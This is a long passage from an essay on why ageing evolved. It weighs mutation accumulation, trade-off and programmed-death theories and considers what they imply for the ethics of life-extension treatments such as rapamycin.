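| 80% | 67% | +6.7% | −3.5% | +3.2% |
| 95% | 23% | +2.3% | −46% | −44% |

The gene spreads at 80 per cent survival, until eventually every animal that reaches 15 dies at that age, but selection eliminates it at 95 per cent. No animal benefits from the deaths at 15 in either case. They are a side effect of the gene that produces the extra births, and at 80 per cent survival the gene would spread faster without them.

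Williams called ageing "an unfavorable character" and held that the direct action of selection always opposes it. Once a gene like the one for bone has spread, selection favours other genes that protect the arteries, but this selection weakens as the damage shrinks, so some damage remains. He also noticed that when one gene makes late survival less likely, fewer births depend on late survival, so selection acts less strongly against the next gene that does harm late in life. This may be what Lander had in mind when he spoke of many mechanisms. Evolution could produce many separate mechanisms that cause the body to fail at about the same age, without any of them having evolved to make room for the young.

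The British biologist Thomas Kirkwood proposed the disposable soma theory in 1977. The soma is the body apart from the eggs and sperm. Repairing it takes energy that an animal could otherwise use for growth and breeding, and an animal in a dangerous world gains little from a body that could last for centuries. According to Kowald and Kirkwood, in mathematical models of this trade-off the level of repair that leaves the most descendants is always below the level that would prevent ageing. Selection can therefore favour a shorter life if living longer means leaving fewer offspring. The individual gains more descendants of its own by putting energy into growth and breeding, and its earlier death contributes nothing to that gain.

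The theories are compatible, and all of them may be true of the same species. But it matters for the moral argument that late-life decline is damage with no compensating benefit under mutation accumulation, while under the other two theories the animal got some benefit in exchange.

### Does danger make animals age faster?

The table fits the best-known prediction in the field, Williams's expectation that species with low adult death rates would age slowly and species with high ones would age fast. But the result for 95 per cent survival depends on the assumption that births fall as survival rises, which keeps numbers stable. At 80 per cent survival an animal can expect four breeding years, so it needs one birth every four years to replace itself (counting one parent for each offspring). At 95 per cent it can expect 19, so the table uses a rate of one birth every 19 years.

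If births didn't fall, the population would grow by about 19 per cent a year. An offspring born early would then count for more than one born late, because it would join a smaller population and start multiplying sooner. In this example, the correction for growth exactly cancels the improvement in survival. The early births are again worth 67 per cent of the total and the births after 15 only 3.5 per cent, so the gene spreads just as it did when life was dangerous. The same would happen if crowding killed adults of every age until the population stopped growing, since that would bring survival back down to 80 per cent.

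In 2019 the biologist Jacob Moorad and colleagues argued on grounds like these that Williams's prediction was wrong, because a danger that threatens all ages equally doesn't by itself change how selection weighs one age against another. Others replied that this argument was oversimplified, and *Density-dependence interacts with extrinsic mortality in shaping life histories* traces much of the dispute to whether crowding limits a population through births or through deaths. In *Extrinsic Mortality Can Shape Life-History Traits, Including Senescence*, Dańko, Burger and colleagues (2018) report mixed evidence from nature, with some tests supporting the prediction and others contradicting it.

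The dispute also affects the popular explanation that we age because so few of our ancestors lived to be old. *The Rarity of Survival to Old Age Does Not Drive the Evolution of Senescence* (Wensink, Caswell and Baudisch, 2016) rejects that explanation. Garson describes a later paper in which Wensink and others argue that selection would weaken with age even in a population where nobody died, provided that the young outnumbered the old. None of this supports Weismann's theory. Both sides accept that late births usually count for less than early ones, but they disagree about what makes the difference larger or smaller.

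### What the experiments found

Michael Rose, at the University of California, Irvine, changed the ages at which selection acted on fruit flies by letting no eggs hatch until half of each generation had died. Only flies still alive and laying late in life had descendants. An essay on Edge reports that after more than 700 generations these flies live over four times as long as ordinary ones. Williams had listed breeding for longevity among the ways to test his theory, and the results fit his general idea that ageing depends on when reproduction happens.

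Rose's long-lived flies fit the idea of a trade-off less neatly. The essay's writer, who founded a company to study them, says that they reproduce more than ordinary flies, whereas some biologists had expected them to reproduce less. Perhaps ordinary flies carry many late-acting mutations with no early benefit, as Medawar supposed, or perhaps a long life has drawbacks that appear only in conditions harsher than a laboratory. The experiment does not rule out a death programme either, since Rose's method would have removed that too.

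The trade-off is clearer in the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. In 1993 Cynthia Kenyon and colleagues found that worms with a mutation in a gene called *daf-2* typically live more than twice as long as normal. Dobson (2023) explains in *The sense behind senescence* that later work found the mutants reproduce 18 to 20 per cent less, and that this reduction comes while they are young. When researchers put them in direct competition with normal worms, the mutants quickly lose. A longer life doesn't make up for having fewer offspring early, because the normal worms' offspring are already breeding. But losing this competition doesn't harm the individual mutant, which still lives twice as long.

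Honey bees offer some support for Kirkwood's theory. Summer workers live for about a month, and winter workers, who stay mostly inside the hive, live four or five times longer. Jack da Silva, of the University of Adelaide, estimated the dangers of foraging from published records of hundreds of marked bees. His models suggested that these dangers explain only part of the gap and that the two groups also age at different rates.

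Recent work has tested the theories in genomes. If selection weakens with age, genes that are more active in old age should carry more harmful mutations. Yıldız, İzgi and colleagues (2025), in *Under the Shadow*, found that selection removes harmful mutations from such genes only weakly, in both whole tissues and particular cell types. Nield (2026), in *The 'Shadow' in Evolution*, reports on a review by the geneticists Handan Melike Dönertaş and Linda Partridge. They cite human studies covering hundreds of thousands of people that also point to weaker selection in old age. Dönertaş thinks that much late-life disease comes from ancient biological pathways that stay active after they have served their main purpose, and that treatments aimed at these pathways are the most likely to succeed.

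The evidence for weakening selection is therefore strong, though it doesn't settle exactly how an ageing body fails. Tsui, Briga and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchrony of ageing among traits in a wild bird population*, found that different traits of wild Seychelles warblers don't age in step. Some defenders of programmed ageing expect this, so it may not count against a single death programme.

### The case that ageing is an adaptation

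A minority of biologists still think that selection favoured ageing itself. The most persistent is Joshua Mitteldorf, who argued that selection had favoured ageing "for its own sake" (Mitteldorf 2004). He acknowledged that biologists had dismissed the idea because it requires strong group selection, and has since tried to show that group selection can be strong enough. In *The Demographic Theory of Aging* (2013), he argues that animals that eat and breed as fast as they can will crowd out their rivals for a time, then wipe out the food their young depend on. He believes that local populations have collapsed this way so often that the survivors are "prudent predators", and that a limited life span is part of their restraint.

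This is a real mechanism, and the argument that a long-lived mutant always wins doesn't refute it if whole populations die out often enough. Whether they do is a factual question. In a simulation by Mitteldorf and John Pepper, epidemics occasionally killed every individual in a connected patch. A programmed age of death evolved because the deaths broke large patches into smaller ones, which limited the epidemics.

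Kowald and Kirkwood rebuilt the model. With the published settings the population died out, but after they lowered fertility they got the same general result. The model also implied that animals in safer environments should die younger, whereas studies of opossums, water fleas, birds and mammals have mostly found the opposite. When they let individuals move, movement split up the patches without killing anyone, and the programmed life span kept getting longer. The original result therefore depended heavily on individuals staying in place, which makes this objection stronger for mobile animals such as mice than for trees. They found similar problems in the other models they examined, including one by André Martins that ties ageing to faster adaptation. Kirkwood was defending his own theory, but he and Kowald published their code so that others could check it.

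The Russian biochemist Vladimir Skulachev suggested that slow decline is useful because it exposes differences that youth hides, not because it controls population. In his example, two young hares, one clever and one stupid, both outrun the fox. When their legs weaken, the clever one survives longer and leaves more young. This requires the muscles to fail before the brain and the reproductive system, so uneven ageing is consistent with his hypothesis. But a clever hare whose legs never weakened would do better than either of them, and the hypothesis doesn't explain why its descendants wouldn't take over.

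The best evidence for programmed death comes from species that breed once and die, which biologists call semelparous. Pacific salmon swim upriver, spawn and quickly deteriorate as hormones from their adrenal glands surge. Some bamboos grow for decades, flower and wither. Males of the small marsupial *Antechinus stuartii* die after a single mating season. In *On the Programmed/Non-Programmed Nature of Ageing within the Life History*, Kirkwood and Melov (2011) accept that selection might limit survival in exceptional circumstances, but maintain that "compelling arguments" rule out the idea that genes for ageing generally programme death. They also see little evidence that semelparous animals and plants are actively destroyed once they have bred. On their view, a salmon is better understood as having put all its resources into breeding once.

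Skulachev (2011), in *Aging as a particular case of phenoptosis*, answered with evidence from plants. Soybeans live for about 90 days and die soon after their seeds ripen, but they live much longer if someone removes the pods. To test whether the seeds drain the plant, experimenters left one cluster of pods and killed the tissue that carries food from the nearest leaf to the pods. The leaf still turned yellow, which suggests that the pods send out a signal or poison. In thale cress, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, disabling two flowering genes produced a woody shrub that set no seed and kept living. Kirkwood and Melov had said that no known mutation abolishes ageing altogether, but this one seems to come close.

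Skulachev has a good case that some organisms actively shut themselves down, but this doesn't show that they do so for the good of the species, or that human ageing works the same way. A plant that will never flower again may lose nothing by dying, and if its death helps its own seeds, ordinary selection among individuals can explain it. People, by contrast, can have children over several decades, and our decline is gradual, starting in some respects while we are still fertile. Williams noted that athletic records already show this decline in men in their thirties.

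The dissenters may be right about humans too, but they don't conclude that we should accept ageing. Skulachev thinks a programme would be good news, because doctors might interrupt it and treat ageing like a disease. Mitteldorf, replying to an article in which Callahan urged scientists to leave ageing alone, called a fixed life span a "tax" that individuals pay to keep their ecosystems stable. He still supports anti-ageing medicine, provided that people keep ecosystems stable by having fewer children and consuming much less.

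### Neglect and trade-offs

Most researchers reject the idea that ageing is an evolved programme. In Scientific American's *The Truth about Human Aging* (2002), 51 scientists led by S. Jay Olshansky published a position statement to warn the public about useless anti-ageing products. One section, *Are There Genes That Govern Aging Processes?*, concludes that "aging is a product of evolutionary neglect, not evolutionary intent". Kirkwood and Aubrey de Grey both endorsed the statement, so scientists can evidently agree about the origin of ageing and still have very different hopes of defeating it. *Do we have genes that exist to hasten aging?* (2015), which reviews newer arguments for a programme, concludes that the answer is "still no".

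On this view, there is no plan for a patient to defy. Even the Nautilus writer who describes death as "working as intended" explains that this means only that selection favours reproduction over immortality. If anything, a treatment that protected old arteries would take further what Williams thought selection had always done weakly, though that is not an argument for the treatment.

The word "neglect" can mislead too. Garson objects that it makes the weakening of selection sound like a judgement on the worth of old people. On the standard explanation, selection weakened because so few people lived to old age. Garson prefers to say that each stage of life has its own evolutionary rationale, and that people evolved to live long after childbearing so that they could guide the young. This is kinder, but it can't tell us how we ought to live either, since it doesn't show that a grandmother who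 would rather travel than mind her grandchildren is failing in a duty.

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued in 2005 that critics of life extension assume evolved traits advance the success of a species or population, but that ageing does not do this. The argument works well against Callahan, whose praise for nature's arrangement depends on natural selection having made it for the species' benefit.

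But Caplan's argument is less decisive than it looks. Foddy, who also rejects the argument from evolution, points out that hardly any trait evolved for the good of a population, so a sensible defender of the argument would appeal to the success of individuals instead. That defender can accept everything Williams and Kirkwood say and still argue that ageing is a side effect of something valuable, such as an active body or protection from disease in youth, and that we may be unable to remove ageing without damaging those benefits. *From metaphor to metric*, a commentary on a recent theory of ageing, similarly calls the decline of the body's repair programmes "evolved prioritization".

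A defender who argues this way no longer claims that ageing is good, only that it came with something good. The case against intervening then depends largely on whether that benefit is already in the past. If a gene made a woman more fertile at 25 and is damaging her arteries at 75, she has already had the benefit and might lose nothing by blocking the gene now. If the same gene is still protecting her from cancer, she has a reason to be careful.

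## Is an evolved trait evidence of what is good for us?

If the gene that damages a woman's arteries also protects her from cancer, she has a practical reason to leave it alone, whatever she thinks about evolution. Some opponents of life extension generalise from cases like this, arguing that selection has adjusted the parts of the body to one another over millions of years, that we understand little of the result, and that anyone who interferes with it will probably do harm. This argument relies on the ordinary duty not to injure people, so it doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". Whether it succeeds depends on how likely the harm is.

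Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in his book *Our Posthuman Future* (2002). He accepts that evolution is blind but says its "ruthless adaptive logic" fits organisms to their surroundings, and he thinks prudent people will not assume they can easily improve on the result. According to a Big Think writer who disagrees with him, Fukuyama sees the struggle against death as a dangerously blind fight against an evolved nature we are far from understanding.

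*Evolution, Genetic Engineering, and Human Enhancement* (Powell, Kahane and Savulescu, 2012) quotes a similar passage from the President's Council on Bioethics, which wrote that the human body and mind are "delicately balanced as the result of eons of gradual and exacting evolution" and are almost certainly at risk from any "ill-considered" attempt to improve them. Ill-considered attempts to improve anything are risky, so hardly anyone would disagree with the Council on this point, and the dispute is about well-considered attempts.

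Fukuyama also has a worry that doesn't depend on risk. He thinks people's deepest fear about biotechnology is "not a utilitarian one at all" but a fear of losing our humanity. Proof that a treatment was safe would answer the argument from prudence but would not calm that fear.

### Failing, harming and doing wrong

Despite its title, Robin Holliday's *The extreme arrogance of anti-aging medicine* mainly predicts that such medicine will fail. Holliday, a British molecular biologist, held that the anatomy and physiology of animals are directly related to their finite life span, so extending life greatly would require reversing or bypassing many separate causes of decline. *An Evolution-Based Model of Causation for Aging-Related Diseases and Intrinsic Mortality* similarly predicts that attempts to postpone ageing will be unfruitful for many years, because hundreds or thousands of genes probably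 affect it, and favours promoting health instead. Williams was even more pessimistic in 1957, when he dismissed the fountain of youth as a scientific impossibility.

Animal experiments count against the strongest forms of this prediction. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay in favour of extending life, says modern ageing research began with single-gene changes like the one in Kenyon's long-lived *daf-2* worms. Thousands of genes may contribute to ageing, but a few pathways seem to affect how fast much of the damage builds up. People may still have less to gain than worms. Ramakrishnan told Nautilus that we already live about twice as long as our body mass would suggest, so evolution may already have made some of the easier gains.

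Even if Holliday was right, the attempt wouldn't necessarily be wrong. A scientist who spends her career on a cure that never works has wasted time and money, but she has wronged nobody unless she deceived patients, injured them or took funds from something better. Whether a drug works is also separate from whether it does harm. One drug might cause cancer without slowing ageing, while another might add ten good years but cause some hearing loss. A patient who already knows that a drug slows ageing only needs to ask about its other effects.

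### If it is so good, why haven't we evolved it?

Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, turned the worry about harm into a test for particular proposals, which they call the evolutionary optimality challenge. Anyone who wants to improve a feature of the body has to explain why, if the change would be so good, we haven't already evolved that way. Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe (2021), in *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge*, compare this with G. K. Chesterton's advice that a reformer who can't see the use of a fence across a road should find out what it is for before clearing it away.

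The test starts from a reasonable fear that trying to improve people will harm them. Mending a car is easier than improving one, and doctors often fail even at mending people. Bostrom and Sandberg cite an estimate that medical treatment causes 2 to 4 per cent of deaths in the United States. They still think a proposal can meet the challenge in three ways.

An evolved trait may no longer be good for us if conditions have changed. When our ancestors were often wounded, blood that clotted quickly saved lives, and this outweighed the added risk of blocked arteries. Wounds are rarer now, so some people benefit from a low dose of aspirin, which reduces clotting, even though it can irritate the stomach.

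What selection favours may differ from what we value. People never evolved a way to switch off their fertility at will, because anyone who used it would have left fewer descendants. That is no reason to think contraception is bad for the people who use it.

Selection may also have been unable to produce a beneficial change. Before surgery existed, people would probably have been better off without an appendix. But a smaller appendix becomes infected more easily, so selection couldn't get rid of it by shrinking it gradually, whereas a surgeon can remove it in one operation.

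If none of these explanations fits, the change may well have a drawback that nobody has noticed. Researchers once engineered mice with unusually good memories, and the mice were also more sensitive to pain.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander has popularised a blunter rule called Algernon's Law. It is named after Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, in which an operation makes a mouse, and then a man, brilliant for a short time. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky used the name for the idea that evolution has probably found most of the simple ways to make people cleverer. Alexander applied the idea to the whole body. He thinks the body already works close to its best, so adding something to it is unlikely to help much unless there is a special reason it should.

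*What is Algernon's Law?* has some sympathy with this as a loose guideline but says people often treat it as a strict law, on which every improvement must make something else worse. The appendix is a counterexample to the strict law if Bostrom and Sandberg are right about it. The looser rule is close to their challenge, except that they spell out what would count as a special reason. A reader of Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, applied the same thinking to ageing and expected "easy" anti-ageing drugs to involve trade-offs, since our present life span already reflects them.

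### Putting ageing to the test

Changed conditions explain at most part of ageing. Our ancestors were often short of food. If that is why selection limited the energy put into repair, as the disposable soma theory would suggest, well-fed people could support more of it. Bostrom and Sandberg suggest increasing the activity of genes that repair DNA, which should prevent some cancers. But one of the best-studied repair pathways uses so much energy that it can damage cells by depleting their supply, and eating more may not fix that shortage. Other trade-offs have little to do with food. *Aging as Loss of Biological Self-Correction* points out that suppressing cancer conflicts with regenerating tissue, and modern conditions don't remove that conflict.

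The difference between fitness and what we value explains much more. In the earlier example of animals with an 80 per cent chance of surviving each year, only about 0.1 per cent of births are to parents over 30. Selection therefore barely acts on health after 30, but a person with the same odds of survival would care about it a great deal. Bostrom and Sandberg count longevity among the traits that may be good for an individual, and healthy longevity among those that may be good for society.

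They add a condition that supporters of life extension could easily overlook. Anyone who relies on this difference should be able to say how the change would have reduced fitness, and should judge that loss acceptable. The long-lived *daf-2* worms, for instance, have about a fifth fewer offspring. A woman of 70 would lose nothing from a similar drop in fertility, while a woman of 25 who wanted children might lose a lot. Whether a drug is a good choice could therefore depend on the age of the person taking it.

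Selection was also unable to make some changes that would have helped almost everyone. The APOE E4 variant raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease but reduces diarrhoea in childhood. Ideally, the variant would be active in infancy and silent by middle age. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that doctors might one day add the variant for its early benefits and then silence or remove it.

Selection is also slow, especially when the advantage is small. By Bostrom and Sandberg's figures, a mutation that raises fitness by 10 per cent takes 92 generations to spread from 0.01 per cent of a population to half of it. One that raises fitness by only 0.1 per cent takes 9,200 generations, or about 230,000 years in humans. In the animal example, a mutation that prevented a fatal disease at 30 would have an advantage of about 0.1 per cent. A beneficial late-life mutation could therefore still be rare hundreds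 of thousands of years after it arose, and its rarity would not be evidence of a hidden drawback.

Biologists' disagreements about why ageing evolved matter less here than they might seem to. Bostrom and colleagues recommend working out what each plausible theory implies. Neither mutation accumulation nor antagonistic pleiotropy gives a patient a reason to put up with a harmful gene whose benefit, if any, is in the past. Even on Mitteldorf's theory, the patient would gain by avoiding ageing, and any harm would fall on other people and the environment.

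But this shows only that a longer life is a reasonable goal, and a particular drug could still be a terrible way to pursue it. Bostrom and Sandberg define a proposed enhancement as an intervention paired with the trait it is supposed to produce. We may understand why selection never gave us longer lives and still know nothing about what a new pill does to the liver.

### Foddy's replies

Bennett Foddy, a philosopher then at Oxford, wrote the fullest reply to the argument from evolution. He begins with the simplest version of the argument and works towards the most cautious.

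1. Selection shaped our traits to serve us well, and ageing is one of them, so changing it will make us worse off.
2. Ageing does us no good in itself, but it is the unavoidable by-product of a body that selection has otherwise made as good as possible.
3. We don't know enough about the genetics and evolution of ageing to be sure that it is safe to change, so we should leave it alone.

Foddy answers the simplest form of the argument by showing that ageing is a collection of largely unrelated processes, each of which comes from evolutionary neglect. Some genes do their harm late in life, such as a common variant of APOE that lowers the average age at which Alzheimer's disease begins from 84 to 68. Oxidation, the chemical damage that reactive oxygen molecules do to cells, is a much older problem that living things faced long before any of those genes existed. The ocean quahog, a clam that can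 live for at least 400 years, resists oxidation much better than we do, but it also grows slowly and hardly moves. Leaving ageing alone would therefore mean leaving dozens of processes alone, and there may be a good case for treating some of them and not others.

Foddy takes the by-product version more seriously. A high rate of activity may also cause more oxidation. The fall in insulin-like growth factor 1 (IGF-1) in old age makes people lose muscle and bone, but it also slows the growth of tumours. He grants that such examples leave room for doubt, but offers two reasons why it shouldn't stop us.

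Ageing became a common problem only recently. Most of our ancestors died fairly young, and farming, medicine and public health later allowed large numbers of people to grow old. The harms of being frail at 80 therefore never influenced which traits natural selection favoured.

This goes a little too far. If the grandmother hypothesis is right, enough women lived past childbearing for the harms of old age to have some effect on selection, though a small one. Because the effect was small, Foddy can still deny that the present balance is the best one for a person of 80. But that doesn't show that any particular treatment would improve the balance, and intervening without enough knowledge may make it worse.

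Foddy's other reason is that ageing depends heavily on our surroundings, including how much we eat and how much we are exposed to free radicals, the reactive molecules that cause oxidation. Both have increased markedly since people began farming. Even someone who believes that selection gave us an ideal balance should therefore be happy for us to undo these changes or counteract them with medicine.

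Undoing a change is safer than counteracting it. Eating less removes something new from a person's life, while taking antioxidant pills adds something new. According to Nautilus, large clinical studies found little evidence that high-dose antioxidants extend life or prevent the diseases of ageing, and some linked them to worse outcomes. The biochemist Nick Lane explained that free radicals act "a little bit like the smoke detector", prompting cells to repair themselves, and that antioxidants in effect disable it. Someone who distrusted the pills because we didn't understand what free radicals were for would have been right.

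Our ignorance may also be a reason to prefer some treatments over others. Fight Aging! agrees that we know too little about metabolism to make good progress by adjusting it, but concludes that researchers should concentrate on repairing damage instead of slowing its build-up. This is sensible where the damage is easy to identify and remove. The argument is weaker for treatments that make old tissue regenerate, because they carry a risk of cancer.

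The bioethicist Walter Glannon drew a more cautious conclusion and urged a long delay before people try to free themselves from the diseases of old age. He pointed to genes that protect against one disease but cause another. One copy of the sickle-cell gene, for example, protects against malaria, but two copies cause sickle-cell disease. Harris and Holm reply that Glannon is relying on the precautionary principle, the idea that we should hold back when an action might do serious harm. His example also shows that a hidden benefit can depend heavily on circumstances, because protection from malaria is worth little where there is no malaria.

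### The risks of doing nothing

A policy of delay looks safe only if we ignore the people who become ill while they wait. Powell and Buchanan (2011), in *Breaking evolution's chains*, argue more generally that people trust the products of evolution too much because they think of natural selection as a master engineer. Selection isn't directed at human well-being. Powell and colleagues note that the people in developed countries who report the greatest well-being generally have fewer children, largely because they plan their families around education and work. A later chapter, also titled *Breaking Evolution's Chains*, describes unaided evolution as wantonly destructive of life and often a cause of suffering on a massive scale.

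Powell and Buchanan conclude that we have good moral reason to pursue deliberate genetic modification. The New Atlantis objects that Buchanan uses evolution as something of a justification for tinkering with nature. But he needs only the point that our present condition isn't a stable state of perfection, so we can't assume that leaving it alone is harmless. The objection would be fair if he instead inferred that we should change our genes because evolution is always changing them. The later chapter also accepts that appeals to the wisdom of nature contain some truth, and calls for rules of caution.

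Powell and Buchanan don't think those rules should depend on why a trait evolved. They object that selection has shaped traits far less perfectly than such rules assume, and that a trait's history is indirect and possibly misleading evidence about what will happen if we change the trait. They would rather study how genes and traits affect one another as a body develops.

Bostrom and colleagues answer that their test doesn't assume evolution produces the best possible body. Overestimating how well selection works would only cause false alarms, so if a proposal still passes, we should be more confident that it is safe.

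That is a good defence of the proposals that pass the test, but false alarms can do harm. If doctors abandon a safe treatment for heart failure because nobody can explain why we didn't evolve its effects, patients die. Powell and Buchanan are also right that direct knowledge is better when we have it. A doctor who knows that a drug weakens the body's defence against bacteria doesn't need to know how that defence evolved. Bostrom and colleagues accept that nobody would need their test if we fully understood the mechanisms involved, and that it can't replace clinical trials.

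### What the treatments have cost

Growth hormone illustrates what evolutionary reasoning can contribute. It makes the body produce IGF-1, which helps maintain muscle and repair tissue. Levels of both hormones fall with age, so clinics have sold growth hormone as a way to stay young. *Adaptation, aging, and genomic information* calls this about as ill-founded as a treatment could be. Evolutionary theory and experimental data both suggest that extra growth hormone would make the body invest more in functions related to reproduction and less in health and survival later on. Nautilus reports that chronically high IGF-1 activity is associated with a greater risk of several cancers, and that animals with less growth hormone and IGF-1 signalling live longer and have less cancer.

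In 1996 Holly Brown-Borg and colleagues reported that male dwarf mice, which make no growth hormone, lived about 50% longer than their normal brothers, and that the difference was even larger in females. But the dwarf mice are tiny, and the females are infertile. Bostrom and Sandberg tell us to look for drawbacks of this kind, which explain why selection didn't favour such mice even though they live longer.

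Jaime Guevara-Aguirre and colleagues followed 99 people in Ecuador whose bodies barely respond to growth hormone because of an inherited defect. Over 22 years they recorded one nonfatal cancer and no diabetes, while 17 per cent of the participants' relatives had cancer and 5 per cent had diabetes. Yet the people with the defect are very short, and they didn't live longer overall, partly because more of them died from accidents, alcohol and seizures. Evolutionary caution about adding growth hormone was justified, but the ordinary level doesn't seem to be best for avoiding cancer either.

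The canakinumab trial shows how hard it can be to weigh a harm even after finding it. Each year, about 4.5 per cent of the heart attack survivors on a placebo had another heart attack, had a stroke or died of cardiovascular disease, compared with about 3.9 per cent of those on the middle dose of the drug. Fatal infections occurred in about 1.8 per 1,000 patients a year on the placebo and 3.1 per 1,000 on the drug, with all doses combined. Treating 1,000 people for a year therefore prevented about six cardiovascular events and caused about one death from infection. Many of the prevented events would not have been fatal, and the difference in total deaths was too small to distinguish from chance.

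Nautilus takes the infections as further proof that the inflammatory response evolved for good reason. It did, but the researchers couldn't have predicted from that reason whether to expect one or fifty extra deaths per 1,000 patients.

Rapamycin, a drug that transplant patients take to prevent rejection, is probably the most promising of the three. It inhibits a protein called mTOR, which promotes growth. In 2009 David Harrison and colleagues reported giving it to mice from the age of 600 days, roughly equivalent to 60 in a person. The age by which 90 per cent of the mice had died rose by 14 per cent in females and 9 per cent in males. Later experiments with higher doses produced larger gains. The mice had benefited from mTOR while they were growing, so inhibiting it afterwards might do them little harm. But researchers also found worse cataracts and more degeneration of the testes in treated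 mice.

Human trials are at a much earlier stage. A small trial called PEARL, published in 2025, gave healthy older adults one of two low weekly doses of rapamycin or a placebo for 48 weeks. The groups had similar rates of adverse events, which is mildly encouraging about safety over a year, but a trial this small and short can't detect rare side effects or ones that take a decade to appear. Rapamycin didn't reduce the fat around the internal organs, which was the trial's main measure, although women on the higher dose gained lean tissue and reported less pain. No trial has yet shown that rapamycin lengthens human life.

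### How much a trial can change

The more likely a trial was to detect a drug's hidden cost, the more a clean result should reduce our worry about it. Suppose that, after thinking about evolution, we believe there is a 50 per cent chance that a drug has a serious hidden cost. If we find no such cost in a large, long trial that had a 90 per cent chance of detecting it, the chance that the drug has the cost falls to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or about 9 per cent. If the trial was so short that it had only a 20 per cent chance of detecting the cost, the same result lowers the chance only to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.5), or about 44 per cent.

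The worry from evolution should therefore influence how researchers test a drug. They should look hardest for harm to the functions of the process it targets, such as fighting infection or suppressing tumours, and follow patients for a long time, because some harms may appear late. Trials can sensibly begin with older patients already at high risk of disease, since they have more to gain soon and less to lose from effects on fertility or harms that take thirty years to develop. A drug that people can stop taking needs less evidence than a change to inherited genes, which their descendants couldn't undo so easily.

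A bad result should count as much as a good one. If a trial found that rapamycin caused fatal infections, that would be a reason to refuse it even if nobody could explain why mTOR had evolved.

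## Does the species' evolutionary future count?

A drug could pass every trial and still do a kind of harm that trials can't detect. Researchers follow patients for a few years, but a population of very long-lived people might take centuries to lose some of its capacity to adapt. Gyngell calls the worry about this loss the second argument from evolution, and it goes roughly like this:

1. Radically longer lives could make humanity less evolvable, through both its genes and its culture.
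2. Humanity would then be more likely to die out, its institutions might do less for people's well-being, and its moral progress might slow.
3. We have reason to avoid those outcomes.
4. Therefore we have a reason not to pursue radical life extension.

Step 3, the bridge premise, is openly a moral claim. Few people would reject it, so any disagreement is likely to be about the predictions in the first two steps. Gyngell claims only that longer lives could reduce evolvability "in principle", so the strength of the argument depends on how large the reduction would be and whether people could make up for it.

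### Good for whom?

In *A short argument against immortality*, Myers (2013) also appeals to the population, but on a different basis, comparing immortal people with cancers. A cancer begins with a cell that escapes the normal limits on its life and then multiplies at the body's expense. Myers thinks that people who perpetuate themselves forever do the same to the population. Myers supports research that would prolong healthy life and objects only to immortality or something close to it.

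But a long life doesn't make a cell cancerous. Most nerve cells in the cortex last as long as the person does, and they do no harm because they don't multiply. A tumour is dangerous because it grows, so its human counterpart would be someone who keeps taking room, money or power from everybody else. One of Myers's readers feared that people with 500 years to accumulate wealth would do that. The fear is reasonable, but it's an objection to hoarding, which people also do within an ordinary life span.

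Cells also exist for the body in a way that people don't obviously exist for the population. A skin cell has no experiences, and the body passes on the same genes whether or not that cell survives, whereas a person has a life that can go well or badly for her. If people were related to the population as cells are to the body, it would be right to discard them whenever that benefited the population, and hardly anyone believes that.

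*A defense of Senexism (Deathism)*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues more directly that ageing is good for the group and that a utilitarian should therefore value it. It relies partly on Mitteldorf's theory that ageing limits epidemics and keeps populations diverse, and extends the theory to bad ideas, which might also spread more easily if nobody died. One critic asked how anything could benefit a society without benefiting its members. Another reader replied that we can discuss what benefits a person without mentioning her cells, and that a society might have goals of its own. The critic answered, "Why should I care?" It is hard to see why anyone should die for a goal that benefits nobody.

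Gyngell's argument survives this objection, because bad institutions and slow moral progress harm the people who live with them. Extinction is a little harder to classify because philosophers disagree about whether people who never exist can lose anything, but it would certainly be bad for the last generation.

The same critic distinguished a desirable change from a prudent one. Someone can think it would be wonderful if nobody grew frail and still worry that we aren't ready for the consequences. Gyngell's three reasons are worries of this kind. They describe problems that longer lives might cause, and they would no longer count in favour of ageing if we could solve those problems.

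### Martins's simulation

The most striking evidence that ageing can help a population adapt comes from a computer model. Martins (2011), in *Change and Aging Senescence as an Adaptation*, placed two populations on a square grid whose cells each had room for one individual. Members of one population died at a fixed age. Members of the other never aged, and died only when a competitor defeated them. In each generation, the model applied these rules:

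1. Every survivor produces an offspring, which lands a short distance away.
2. The offspring inherits its parent's fitness, which here means its strength as a competitor. Mutation raises this number by a fixed amount, lowers it by the same amount or leaves it alone, with equal probability.
3. If two individuals land in the same cell, only one survives. An individual with fitness *f* beats one with fitness *g* with probability *f* ÷ (*f* + *g*).
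4. Everybody's fitness falls by a small constant amount, to represent a changing world.

In an early version of the paper, Martins reports what happened when the ageing individuals died at five generations old and mutations changed fitness by 0.1.

| Mutation | Fall in fitness per generation | Grid | Runs won by the ageing population |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 51 × 51 | 0 of 20 |
| Yes | 0 | 51 × 51 | 7 of 50 |
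| Yes | 0 | 101 × 101 | 0 of 20 |
| Yes | 0.005 | 51 × 51 | 10 of 50 |
| Yes | 0.01 | 51 × 51 | 23 of 50 |
| Yes | 0.01 | 101 × 101 | 39 of 50 |

Without mutation or environmental change, the ageing population always died out, as the standard theory predicts. With mutation alone it won a few times, but probably by luck, since it never won on the larger grid, where luck matters less. When the environment also changed quickly, it won most of the runs on the larger grid. Each new generation was then slightly better adapted than the one before, and individuals born four generations later were about 1 per cent fitter on average. Some older individuals still survived by chance, and ageing helped by removing them and freeing their places on the grid for fitter competitors.

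The result depends on fairly particular conditions. The ageing population lost its advantage if its members died too young, mutations were too large or the world changed too fast. Offspring also had to settle far enough from their parents to invade new territory but close enough for relatives to fill most of the vacant cells. Martins acknowledges that change is faster in the model than in reality and that the model needs more work before anyone applies it to a real situation. Kowald and Kirkwood had further objections. But *A scenario for an evolutionary selection of ageing* (2024), using a newer model, also found that ageing populations were more evolvable and more successful than ageless ones, so Gyngell's "in principle" seems justified.

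Big Think went much further and reported that if humans became immortal, the species would be at a biological disadvantage. The simulation can't show that. Each time step in the model is one generation, so an individual that dies after five steps has lived about 125 human years, longer than Jeanne Calment did. If the model is taken literally, the winners in the table already had radically extended lives. Martins found that a population dying at ten generations, or about 250 years, could also have an advantage. The model might be evidence against never ageing, but it gives no reason to prefer a life of 80 years to one of 125.

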